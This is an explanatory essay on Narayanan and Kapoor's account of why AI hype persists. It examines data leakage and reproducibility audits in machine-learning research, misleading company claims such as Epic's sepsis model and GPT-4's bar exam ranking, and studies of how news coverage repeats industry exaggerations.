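# Why Myths about AI Persist: Narayanan and Kapoor's Account of AI Hype

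## What Narayanan and Kapoor claim about the sources of AI hype

AI hype consists of claims about artificial intelligence that go beyond the evidence, whether or not the speaker believes them. Companies make such claims in advertising, researchers in papers and journalists in headlines. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, try to explain why these claims persist and why so many people accept them. They argue that each group has its own reasons to overstate what AI can do, and that each makes overstatement easier for the other two.

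Narayanan is a professor and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor, a doctoral student when the book came out, had earlier worked at Facebook on AI for content moderation (finding and removing forbidden posts). Elizabeth Quill recounts in Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* that the book grew out of a 2019 talk by Narayanan, "How to recognize AI snake oil", whose slides went viral. Princeton University Press published the book in September 2024 and released a paperback with a new preface and epilogue a year later. By then Narayanan and Kapoor had started a follow-up project on AI's future effects, and they renamed their newsletter after it, as they explain in AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*.

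Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the hype starts with the word "AI", which covers very different technologies. They ask the reader to imagine a language with only the word "vehicle" for bikes, trucks and spacecraft, whose speakers argue over whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. They therefore distinguish generative AI from predictive AI. Generative AI, such as chatbots, produces text, images or other content. Predictive AI forecasts outcomes, often about individual people, to guide decisions such as whom to hire or whom to release on bail. They think generative AI has made real progress, but that its products are immature and unreliable. They find most of the snake oil, which they define as "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised", in predictive AI.

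One of their cases is an 85-year-old American on Medicare, the state-subsidised health insurance for older people. Software estimated that she would be ready to leave care in 17 days. When the day came, she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better software would fix such errors, because people's lives depend on shocks that no dataset records. *A sneak peek into the book*, a preview posted on their AI Snake Oil newsletter in 2022, describes a competition that Princeton colleagues ran in 2017. Hundreds of researchers tried to predict how children's lives would go from more than 10,000 data points. The best methods barely beat a simple regression on four facts, including race and the mother's education.

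Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose AI. They describe themselves as enthusiastic users of generative AI and think it can help most knowledge workers, as Boulter notes in *Review of AI Snake Oil* (2026). Narayanan told Hendrix (2024), in *AI Snake Oil: Separating Hype from Reality*, that he considers himself a techno-optimist and was building AI apps to teach his children phonics. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new work, called their book "two books in one" and said the title describes only one of them. That split matters for the argument about hype because snake oil is a product that fails, while people can also hype a product that works by claiming more for it than the evidence supports.

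### From the newsletter to chapter 7

Narayanan and Kapoor state their thesis in the 2022 preview: "Researchers, companies, and the media can (even unwittingly) collude to create hype about AI". They add that public understanding is "collateral damage". "Collude" is an odd verb here because it normally implies an agreement, and "even unwittingly" means that none is needed. A founder who wants customers, a scientist who wants attention and a reporter on deadline can create hype together without ever meeting or lying.

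The idea reappears in chapter 1 of the book, in the section "The AI Hype Vortex". As Boulter summarises that chapter, fraudsters profit from buyers' uncertainty, universities seek engagement at the risk of sensationalising their findings, and understaffed newsrooms get clicks by repeating the industry's hype, whether optimistic or alarming. Chapter 7, *Why Do Myths about AI Persist?* (pages 227 to 257), discusses the subject in full. Its seven sections cover how AI hype differs from earlier technology hype, the field's own history of hype, companies' weak incentives for transparency, the reproducibility crisis in AI research, misleading news coverage, public figures, and readers' cognitive biases.

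### A field with a habit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the AI hype cycle is a loop of mutual reinforcement, with no built-in plateau. "Hype cycle" usually refers to a curve drawn by the consultancy Gartner, in which expectations for a new technology shoot up, crash, and then settle on a realistic plateau. Edward Ongweso Jr. reports in The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* that Narayanan and Kapoor reject that picture for AI.

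Narayanan and Kapoor describe several AI booms, the first of them decades before startups sold hiring software. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt's team created the Perceptron, an artificial neuron for matching patterns. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on its limits in 1969, and in 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill, in a report for the UK government, called much of the field's progress "illusory". Funding dried up in the first AI winter. Expert systems, programs that encode the rules specialists use, revived the field in the 1980s, but another winter followed by the end of the decade. The present boom dates from 2012, when a neural network won ImageNet, a contest in classifying images. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in these booms researchers and funders spurred each other on in "a feedback loop", while sceptical peer reviewers discouraged work on whatever had fallen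 out of favour.

Ongweso objects that this history leaves out the military. The US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine in 1958, and the CIA used it from 1960 to 1964 to identify military targets. If that is right, some of the field's most important early funders already had a use in mind and did not need researchers' enthusiasm to persuade them. Researchers may still have oversold their work, but the objection weakens the idea that overselling brought in the money.

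### What each group gains

Companies have the most obvious motive for hype, because bold claims attract customers and investment. Unlike scientists, they don't have to get their claims past peer reviewers, and they can keep their products closed to anyone who might check. Calling a product AI helps to sell it even when humans perform the task behind the scenes. According to AI Snake Oil, research has found that venture capitalists and corporate clients are easily swayed by such claims and don't inspect them closely. Politicians can be just as receptive. When members of the US Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg in April 2018 about hate speech, fake news and election interference on Facebook, he answered each time that AI tools would take care of the problem, and the legislators mostly accepted this.

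Researchers compete for publication and attention, and they put out striking results. Many of these results can't be reproduced, sometimes because of data leakage, an error in which a model is tested with information it would lack in real use. Scientists in other fields, such as radiology and economics, then adopt the methods, and misplaced trust in AI leads them to check flashy results less than they should. Reporters also pick up the results. Narayanan and Kapoor don't explain in the preview how research claims reach companies, but presumably vendors can quote the papers.

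The main pressure on journalists is money. Newsroom budgets have been cut severely, and the cheapest AI story is a lightly rewritten press release with one quote added. A sensational headline and a misleading stock photo then add to the hype. LLRX's review *Recognizing And Dealing With AI Snake Oil* also highlights the book's criticism of access journalism, in which reporters go easy on companies to keep good relations with them, and of a viral New York Times column about a chatbot that "wanted to be alive". Buyers, investors, students and the general public read all this. AI Snake Oil's *Exercises and discussion prompts* invites students to test news articles against a checklist of eighteen pitfalls.

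Public figures don't fit fully into any of the three groups, which may be why they get their own section. Celebrities, executives and policymakers can gain funding, influence over legislation or attention by making grand statements, and their fame spreads those statements to people who would never read a press release. Narayanan and Kapoor take issue with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, who published *The Age of AI* together in 2021. Boulter quotes the three men's suggestion that AI may possess "a form of logic that humans have not achieved or cannot achieve". Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such claims that AI is not so mysterious. They say that where scientists don't understand it, the reason is that society has spent too little on studying it compared with building it, and that when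 outsiders don't understand a particular product, it is usually because the company has shut them out.

That is a good answer to the claim that AI is beyond human understanding, but a weaker one to the idea that AI might discover things people have not. Someone can believe AI might make such discoveries without finding how it works mysterious.

### Why readers go along

Exaggerated claims about AI come from several sources, and they do harm mainly because readers don't discount them. The last section of chapter 7 explains why readers don't. People tend to anthropomorphise software, treating it as an agent with human qualities, and so they trust it in ways that aren't justified. For example, a chatbot that writes fluent sentences seems to mean what it says. In a February 2023 post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor held companies and journalists jointly responsible for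 encouraging this tendency.

People also overestimate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They feel sure they know how something works until asked to explain it. A manager who vaguely knows that a piece of software "learns from data" may feel informed enough to buy it without asking what data it learns from or how it was tested. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, Narayanan and Kapoor also cite automation bias, the habit of relying too much on automated systems, and give the example of airline pilots who followed wrong advice from a failure detector.

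Biases of this kind explain why people believe a claim, but not whether the claim is false. In their 2022 preview, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor saw a sign of the public's "warped understanding" in people's readiness to believe that AI would probably reach human-level intelligence within ten years. At the end of 2026, with more than half of that time left, the belief no longer looks foolish.

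### Once round the loop

Hype passes from companies and laboratories through newsrooms to the public, and the resulting confusion benefits the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the preview that companies "both capitalize on and contribute to public confusion". When the public can't tell one kind of AI from another, every seller benefits from the reputation of the most impressive kind. This brings in sales and investment, which encourage companies to make more such claims.

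In an invented example, a startup sells hospitals a program that forecasts which nurses will resign within a year, and announces that it is 93% accurate. The figure comes from a study with a university team, who didn't notice that their test records included the dates of some nurses' exit interviews. The university puts out a press release to attract attention. A reporter with three stories due rewrites it under a headline about an AI that knows you will quit before you do. A hospital administrator who is short of nurses reads the article, imagines something like a shrewd colleague who watches the staff, and buys the program. An investor reads it too. The startup's next announcement cites the study, the article and the new customer, and says that the program can now detect burnout as well. Another laboratory sees that funding is available for the subject and applies for it, and the reporter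 has a reason to call again.

Nobody in the story lied, but several people could have stopped the hype. The university team could have checked their records more carefully, the reporter could have called an outside statistician, and the administrator could have asked for a trial on the hospital's own staff. Each check would have taken time or money, and they lost nothing by skipping it.

The authors make the same complaint about real cases: misleading the public has few consequences. Their example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outdo them within five years. Six years later, they write, no AI had come close to replacing radiologists, and Hinton denied ever having predicted that it would. (Reading scans better than a radiologist and replacing one are different things, but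 the advice to stop training them only makes sense if you expect replacement.)

### Who buys it

Chapter 7 covers the supply of snake oil, and chapter 8 covers the demand, which Narayanan and Kapoor trace to "broken institutions", organisations too short of money or too badly run to do their jobs. Narayanan gave Hendrix the example of hiring. A personnel department gets hundreds or even thousands of applications for one position and needs a shortlist. He thinks many hiring tools are "elaborate random number generators", but even a random number generator cuts the list to ten names and gives the department an excuse for its choice. Telling the department the truth about the software might not change much, since it would still have too many applications. The remedies in chapter 8 therefore include partial lotteries for jobs, grants and college places, which would make the randomness explicit.

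Ongweso thinks "broken" is the wrong word for many of the customers. On this view, police departments, border authorities and armies buy predictive systems because the systems serve their purposes, and they would want them even if the predictions were bad. Kapoor concedes something similar about social media companies. He told Hendrix that they build much of the most advanced AI themselves, and that he doesn't think its false promise fools them; they make deliberate business decisions about where to use it. Customers like these would want AI without being misled about it, so the more of them there are, the less of the market hype can explain.

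### Three claims of different strength

The modest version of this thesis, which is easily confused with a much stronger one, is that companies, researchers and journalists each exaggerate. Anyone can test this for each group by comparing its claims with what the systems did.

A stronger claim is that each group passes on the others' exaggerations. Showing that all three exaggerate would not prove this, because each might have become excited independently about the same real advance. Proving it requires tracing particular claims from a press release to an article, or from a paper to a sales page.

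Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest claim is that AI hype sustains itself. Coverage and confusion bring in money, the money rewards new claims, and the exaggeration continues without any new outside cause. The obvious rival explanation is that AI keeps improving and each improvement causes new excitement. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require evidence of hype growing where the technology had not improved.

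The history Narayanan and Kapoor recount also limits this last claim. The hype collapsed twice because the applications disappointed the people paying for them. So the loop lasts at most until users notice that a product doesn't work well. Chatbot users can notice this in an afternoon, but an employer who buys a hiring tool may never notice, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. If the loop can sustain itself anywhere, it should be in predictive AI, which includes hiring tools and is where Narayanan and Kapoor find most of the snake oil.

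## Audits of research and product claims

The claim that researchers and companies exaggerate is the easiest part of the thesis to test, and Narayanan and Kapoor have done much of the testing themselves. They have focused on data leakage, the error behind the invented nurse program's 93% accuracy.

### How a useless model can look excellent

*K-fold cross-validation*, a set of Stanford University teaching notes, simulates a study in which researchers use measurements of 1,000 genes to predict which of 200 people have cancer. The measurements are random numbers and a coin flip decides who has cancer, so any model will be wrong about half the time on new people.

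With 1,000 random genes, about 50 will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. The researchers look at all 200 people and keep the 20 genes most strongly linked to cancer. They then test a model based on those genes by ten-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the people into ten groups, training the model on nine, counting its errors on the tenth, and repeating until each group has been used as the test group. The average error is 3%.

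The model never trains on the people in the test group, but the researchers also used those people's data to choose the genes for the model, so the lucky patterns hold for them too. If the researchers instead choose the genes afresh in each round, using only the nine training groups, the measured error goes back up to nearly 50%.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Four occur when researchers fail to keep training and test data apart: they have no test data, prepare both sets together, choose variables using both (the mistake with the genes), or leave copies of the same record in both. Another type is giving the model an input it shouldn't have, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs to treat it.

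In the other three types, the test data don't match the claim. Researchers may test a forecasting model on events that came before some of its training data. They may put tissue samples from one patient in both the training and test sets and then claim that the model works on new patients. Or they may test on an unrepresentative sample, as in a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

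### Counting the affected papers

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected 20 earlier reviews from 17 fields in their July preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, and counted 329 papers affected by leakage. The journal version a year later drew on 22 reviews but counted only 294 papers. The drop probably comes mostly from radiology. The preprint counted all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, while the running list that the two men maintain on a Princeton University website of the same name counts 16 of them. By May 2024, that list had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

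The total has grown mainly because there are more reviews, so the growth doesn't show that the problem is getting worse. A single review of attempts to predict legal decisions supplies 156 of the 648 papers. The share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to 17 of 17 in one of satellite imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors, so a field whose papers had no such errors would not be on the list. They call their count a lower bound, which is fair because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code, but the count doesn't measure what share of papers are flawed.

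### The civil war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan did check the code for one subject, civil war prediction. Political scientists had long studied civil war with logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of facts about a country, such as its GDP and poverty rate, into a probability. Then several papers reported that newer, more complex models predicted civil war far better, in some cases almost perfectly.

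Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a systematic search and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage. These four were the only ones that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression, and all had appeared in top political science journals.

Most of the errors came from missing data. Records on poor or war-torn countries have gaps, and researchers fill them with estimates based on the rest of the data. One team filled the gaps in its training and test data together, so information from the test set got into the training set. Two other teams misused a dataset whose gaps someone had already filled. The remaining team gave its model inputs that were proxies for civil war itself.

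Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, an older method, in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to one where it didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The regressions did this well even though political scientists had designed them to explain past wars, not to predict new ones.

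If four errors fell on 12 papers at random, the chance of their hitting those particular four would be 1 in 495. That figure overstates the case a little, because two of the teams made the same kind of mistake with a ready-made dataset. The pattern may reflect incentives, if journals prefer surprising results and errors tend to produce them. Or perhaps complex models are easier to get wrong, which would have little to do with incentives. Kapoor and Narayanan partly support this second explanation, having found that complex models picked up false patterns more readily than logistic regression did.

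According to the Kapoor and Narayanan preprint, nobody could have found the four errors by reading the papers, so peer reviewers had little chance of catching them. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", a form with 21 questions about how they avoided leakage, and report that it would have exposed all four errors. But they already knew about the errors when they tried the form, so this is a weak test of whether it would help a busy reviewer who didn't know about them.

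The errors also don't show that anyone meant to exaggerate. According to the Princeton University website, such failures are not a sign of careless authors, and Narayanan has had several in his own work. The website adds that a failure shows that the evidence for a paper's claim falls short, not that the claim is false. This fits the "even unwittingly" in the thesis, but it makes leakage poor evidence about motives, because the code looks the same whether a researcher made an honest mistake or was ambitious and preferred not to look for one.

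### How much AI research can others check?

Leakage is a problem in sciences that borrow AI methods. According to the preview on AI Snake Oil, a different audit, of AI research itself, found that none of 400 recent papers at top AI conferences documented its methods in enough detail for an independent team to verify the work.

In a 2018 audit, *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo checked 400 papers from two conference series against their list of the details a paper should give about its method, data and experiment. No paper gave every detail, and on average the papers gave between 20% and 30% of the details for each of these three categories.

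The preview slightly exaggerates this, which is awkward in a text about exaggeration. A paper can omit a detail and still give others enough information to reproduce its results. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports that Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers by programming their methods from scratch and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The 400 papers were also not very recent by 2022, since they came from the conferences of 2013 to 2016.

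Documentation has improved a lot since then. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share that documented at least five of seven key items rose from 8% to 43%. Only 1.7% documented all seven in 2024, but that figure is now a poor measure of how well the field documents its work.

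Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. They calculated these figures from an earlier team's success rates, without rerunning any experiments. That team reproduced 86% of papers with open code and data, and 33% of those with open data only. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and another 27% had only the data, so the estimate for that year is 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 0.64. The improvement in sharing is well established, but the reproducibility estimate is rough because the earlier team's rates come from small samples, six of seven papers and five of fifteen.

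When an audit reruns published work, a high failure rate can mostly reflect the auditors' limited time and computing. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce 133 results from conference papers. They failed on 85, but judged that the authors had nothing to fix in 68 of those cases. The most common obstacle was that a full rerun would have taken too much time or computing. Of the 48 results that did run, three still needed correction because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

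Sharing code lets others find a paper's errors if they check, but it doesn't make the paper correct. All four flawed civil war papers came with shared code, which is how Kapoor and Narayanan found the mistakes. Sharing practices also differ outside the leading conferences. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that 67 of 101 studies that used machine learning to predict software defects linked to their data or said specifically what data they had used.

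### Do false results spread further?

Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that overoptimism about prediction can feed on itself, which would make errors matter more to their thesis. They cite a 2021 paper in which Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found that results that fail to replicate are cited more often than results that hold up. An inflated result attracts citations, the citations make the method look established, and more people try it.

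This is the closest the research audits come to showing a loop, and the evidence is weak. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied replications in psychology, economics and general science journals, not machine learning. Their finding also has a simpler explanation. Surprising results attract citations and are more likely to be wrong, so citations and errors would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

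Kapoor and Narayanan also write that hype about commercial AI can spill over into science. This is plausible and would link two of the three groups, but they don't measure the effect.

### Companies

Audits of companies are rarer because companies have more control over what outsiders can see. Even when they publish research, they may document it less well. *Standing on the Feet of Giants* reports that, among 325 experimental AI papers, academic papers scored higher than those with industry authors on 15 of 16 items. But only three of the differences were statistically significant, and companies had written just ten of the papers on their own.

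The best-known outside test of a commercial product examined a model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software. The model warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The test covered only one hospital, and models often do worse on patients unlike those they were trained on. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs to know how well it works on its own patients, and Epic's figures gave the wrong impression of that.

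According to *AI Snake Oil*, HireVue's hiring software inferred applicants' personalities from questions such as whether their desk was busy or minimal. Narayanan told Matsakis (2023), in *The Princeton researchers calling out 'AI snake oil'*, that there had been "zero studies" of such tools because companies don't publish their data or give researchers access. He said he very strongly suspected that whole sectors were selling snake oil.

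"Suspected" is the right word, because a lack of studies means that the sellers haven't shown that their products work, but it doesn't prove that the products are snake oil. Narayanan and Kapoor want to require companies to show that their systems work before anyone uses them on people, which is reasonable even if some of the tools turn out to be decent.

Companies sometimes exaggerate deliberately. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) mentions that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on the ImageNet test so that it could advertise better results, and that Amazon misrepresented how police could use its face recognition software. The motive is much clearer in these cases than in the civil war papers. But these cases became known because somebody caught the company, so we can't tell from them how many others do the same.

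Some company claims are true but misleading. When OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in 2023, it advertised high scores on professional exams, including the bar exam for American lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor give such scores little weight for two reasons. The model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in its training data, which is a form of leakage. Exam questions also differ from lawyers' daily work. An exam is a useful sign of competence in people because someone who can recall the law has usually learned other things too, but nobody can assume the same of software. Thais makes a related point about "construct validity", meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Neither objection shows that the model would be bad at legal work, which someone would have to test directly.

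### Is a weak prediction worthless?

The Princeton prediction contest, which used data from the long-running Fragile Families study, avoided much of the trouble with leakage. The organisers withheld the test answers, so none of the 160 teams could tune a model to them, even by accident. The teams predicted six outcomes, such as a child's school grades and whether the household suffered material hardship. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the book that the best models were "only slightly better than a coin flip".

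In *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, a review on a blog about behavioural economics and data science, Collins (2026) thinks this understates the results. The contest scored models by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. A model that guesses the average for everyone scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

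An R² of 0.2 is better than it sounds. Under certain assumptions, it means a correlation of about 0.45 (roughly the square root of 0.2) between prediction and outcome. Collins imagines students whose marks average 65, with a standard deviation of 15. The 10% of students the model ranks highest would average about 77. Or suppose a school can give extra help to 100 of its 1,000 children. Picking them at random would reach about 10 of the 100 who need help most, while using the model would reach nearly 30.

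Collins is right that the coin flip is a bad comparison. Nearly tripling the number of children found is a real gain when the help is something like tutoring, which does no harm to a child who didn't need it. But the model would still miss 70 of the 100 and give their places to others. Such errors would be much harder to defend if the model were used to decide whom to keep in jail. The case for using predictions is weaker for the four outcomes with an R² of 0.05, although Collins notes that three of them are yes-or-no outcomes, for which R² tends to be low even when a model ranks people fairly well.

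The objection is a weaker defence of the companies that sell predictive AI. Since a regression on four facts did nearly as well in the contest, a school could get most of the benefit without buying anything complicated. The same is largely true of COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Given one person who went on to be arrested and one who didn't, COMPAS rated the first as riskier 64% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor again compare this to a coin flip, and Collins again objects. But a formula that uses only a defendant's age and number of prior offences does about as well. Collins complains that the book reports this but doesn't recommend the formula, which is free and which anyone can check.

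## Studies of news coverage and its readers

Most people hear claims about AI from the news rather than from the papers and sales documents behind them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's account depends on journalists repeating exaggerations and readers believing them. There is good evidence that journalists sometimes repeat exaggerations, but much less evidence about what readers then believe.

### The eighteen pitfalls

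In September 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed more than 50 articles about AI from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times and the technology sites TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and listed 18 recurring faults. They introduced the list in a newsletter post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, and illustrated each fault with a real article in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022).

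Four of the faults are misleading comparisons between software and people, such as illustrating an article about financial software with a robot. Six are claims that are exaggerated, wrong or impossible to test. Two come from relying on people with something to sell. The other six involve leaving out or playing down a product's limits, including the human work that keeps it running.

In November 2021, for example, the Financial Times published an article about Sciolink, a remote proctoring product that monitors students while they sit exams at home. The article quoted almost nobody except the product's makers. Students, non-profit groups and senators had already protested against such software, but the article didn't discuss the software's risks or limits.

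Narayanan and Kapoor found 19 problems in a single 2019 New York Times article about Bakpax, a program for marking homework. According to the article, the program "teaches itself how to score", but Bakpax only compared students' answers with correct ones that someone had entered. The article also cited research as showing that machine learning systems can teach better than human tutors, but the study it linked to never mentions machine learning.

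A CNN article from the same year said that AI might diagnose disease as well as specialists do. The research behind it found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed sound reporting practices. One expert told CNN that this was the real story, but CNN put the quotation near the end.

The list shows that respected outlets make these mistakes, but not how often. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how they picked the articles or how many had each fault, and they started looking because they had already noticed a lot of misleading coverage.

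One of their examples has also aged badly. They criticised a 2021 New York Times article for predicting, without evidence, that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the checklist came out. The complaint about evidence was fair, but a reader who learned to dismiss such predictions would have been poorly prepared for the next few years.

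### What the counts show

Researchers measure how common something is in the news with content analysis, which means coding a sample of articles by fixed categories and counting the results. An early example, the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), covered eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Industry supplied more of the sources than any other group. According to the press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives.

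These figures show who set the agenda, but not how much of the coverage was hype. A harsh review of a new gadget also counts as an article about an industry product, and a company's engineer may be telling the truth. The Reuters Institute also concluded that coverage often amplified self-interested claims about AI, but that judgement about content is harder to quantify.

*AI Literacy & Communication*, from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), covers later years and reviews about two dozen studies of AI news. Several of the researchers still worry that reporters depend too much on sources with a financial stake and lack the expertise to check their claims. Coverage of AI in healthcare and business tends to be positive, while coverage of biased data and cybercrime is negative.

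These studies don't settle whether industry still dominates coverage as much as it did in 2018, or whether reporters have become more critical. Most of the research CNTI reviewed stops before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The studies are also hard to combine into a trend, because they cover different countries and outlets and use different search terms. One team may collect articles that mention "artificial intelligence" or "big data", while another also searches for mentions of robots and algorithms. CNTI says that few of the findings are conclusive.

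CNTI reports that articles about AI in general tend to treat it as inevitable and focus on economic competition, while articles about a particular system and its current uses are more measured. This finding does fit Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the word "AI". If the finding holds up, an editor could reduce hype just by asking reporters to name the product and say what it does.

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, thinks reporters still tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, according to Straight Arrow's 2026 article *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*. (He belongs to the CNTI group behind the review, so his view isn't independent support for it.) But in 2023 he had said that coverage of a new technology typically starts out either utopian or apocalyptic and becomes more nuanced after some months. If so, journalists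 partly correct their own excesses, which would count against the idea that hype sustains itself.

Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, is less hopeful. She told Straight Arrow that coverage lacks follow-up on whether the product worked, whether anyone adopted it, and what it cost them. By the time a reporter could find out, the newsroom has moved on to the next release. She and Simon could both be right if the general tone improves while most individual claims go unchecked.

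### Following a claim into print

Tracing particular claims to their source is a better test of whether journalists pass on companies' exaggerations. Kapoor and Narayanan did this with Bakpax, a program that The New York Times said could "read students' handwriting" and "auto-grade" their work. They found the same phrases on an archived copy of the company's website.

*How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, a 2024 radio report by Loewinger, describes several more cases, including that of Devin, which the startup Cognition called an AI software engineer. Cognition released videos of Devin, but the public couldn't try it. According to the journalist Julia Angwin, WIRED and Bloomberg still wrote about it as if it did everything the videos suggested. Carl Brown, a programmer with 35 years' experience, later repeated one of the tasks himself in 36 minutes. Timestamps in the video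 showed that Devin had taken more than six hours, partly because it was fixing its own errors.

Television news also repeated OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The comparison group had taken the exam in February, when many candidates are retaking it after failing. An MIT researcher later put the model at the 48th percentile among people who had passed. GPT-4's ability was real, since it still passed, but its ranking was inflated. The correction came about a year later, after news outlets had widely reported the original figure.

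In these cases, exaggerations spread from companies to the press. But critics picked the cases because they were bad, so they can't be used to estimate what share of company claims the press repeats. They also cover only part of the loop. Loewinger doesn't trace whether the articles about Devin brought Cognition more customers or investment, or whether any such gain led it to make bolder claims.

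Angwin had criticised the coverage in a New York Times column, and a WIRED writer replied that AI would improve and prove her wrong. Coding software has improved enormously since then, so the forecast was good. But it didn't justify the articles, because readers thinking of buying Devin in 2024 needed to know what it could do then. Angwin says that journalists should assess the present and recent past and not predict the future, but she also quotes with approval a prediction that AI will take years to become as smart as a cat.

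### Access

According to LLRX, the book criticises access journalism, which works because companies decide who gets interviews and early information. Om Malik, a veteran technology journalist, thinks this has become normal, and in *Why Tech (&) Media is complicated* (2026) he calls access "table stakes" across all media. He says that companies seldom leaked to him because he didn't take part, and that finding scoops without their help was hard and has become harder.

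Steven Levy, who has covered technology for more than forty years and writes for WIRED, defended reporting that relies on access to companies in a 2025 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review. For a profile of Anthropic, he sat in on meetings and interviewed its chief executive several times. He says he gives the companies he covers a fair hearing but also talks to outsiders and critics. He thinks the details he gets are useful to everyone, because critics can hold a company to what it told him. He also thinks AI isn't overhyped, and that anyone can see this by using a large language model.

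That last point is strong for chatbots, which a reporter can try without permission, but it doesn't help with a hiring tool or a sepsis alarm.

Levy's answer also leaves out how companies choose which reporters get access. He thinks his reputation for fair stories helped him with Anthropic. But after his book on Facebook, the company told him that he had done a fair job and that nobody would ever get such access again. Mark Zuckerberg now prefers podcasters who don't press him. Even if every reporter were honest, the coverage would still favour the companies, because they can pick the reporters they expect to be sympathetic.

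Still, reporters' need for access to companies can't explain some of the worst articles on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. The New York Times hardly depended on Bakpax for future stories, and the Financial Times had little to lose by annoying the makers of Sciolink. The shortage of money that Porto, Narayanan and Kapoor all blame better explains these cases, because it leaves reporters no time to call a critic.

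Reporters with little access to the big technology companies can still do good work. CNTI describes journalists in Ghana and Nigeria who rarely get to speak to these companies and rely instead on workers, labour advocates, leaked documents and freedom of information requests. They have reported on the psychological harm that Facebook moderators suffer from their work and on police use of face recognition.

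### From coverage to belief

To establish that coverage misleads the public, researchers would have to show that it changes what people think AI can do. They could give half of a group of readers an article in a company's own words and the other half a plain description of the same product, then compare the readers' estimates of the product's abilities with test results. CNTI lists experiments on how wording and framing affect beliefs about AI as research that still needs to be done, so it has no figure for how much a headline raises a reader's estimate.

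The closest experiments in its review concern news written with AI's help. Several studies found that audiences overestimate how much newsrooms use AI and how independently it works. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2024 that people are sceptical of headlines labelled "AI-generated", even when a human wrote them, because they assume that AI did all the work. The word "AI" therefore seems to make people imagine more automation than there is, but here it made them trust the headlines less, which is the opposite of what a seller wants.

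*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that describing AI in human terms helps produce the misperceptions on which hype depends. This is plausible and fits people's tendency to treat software as a person, but the argument is philosophical and the paper does not test it on readers.

People who work on AI also make confident claims about the influence of the press. In CJR's *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, a 2023 guide that Kapoor wrote with the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen, the researcher Margaret Mitchell says that inaccurate headlines often influence lawmakers. The podcaster Paris Marx told Loewinger that flattering coverage of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped him persuade European officials to weaken their AI law. But Time magazine revealed that OpenAI had also lobbied those officials directly, and lobbying can work without help from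 the press.

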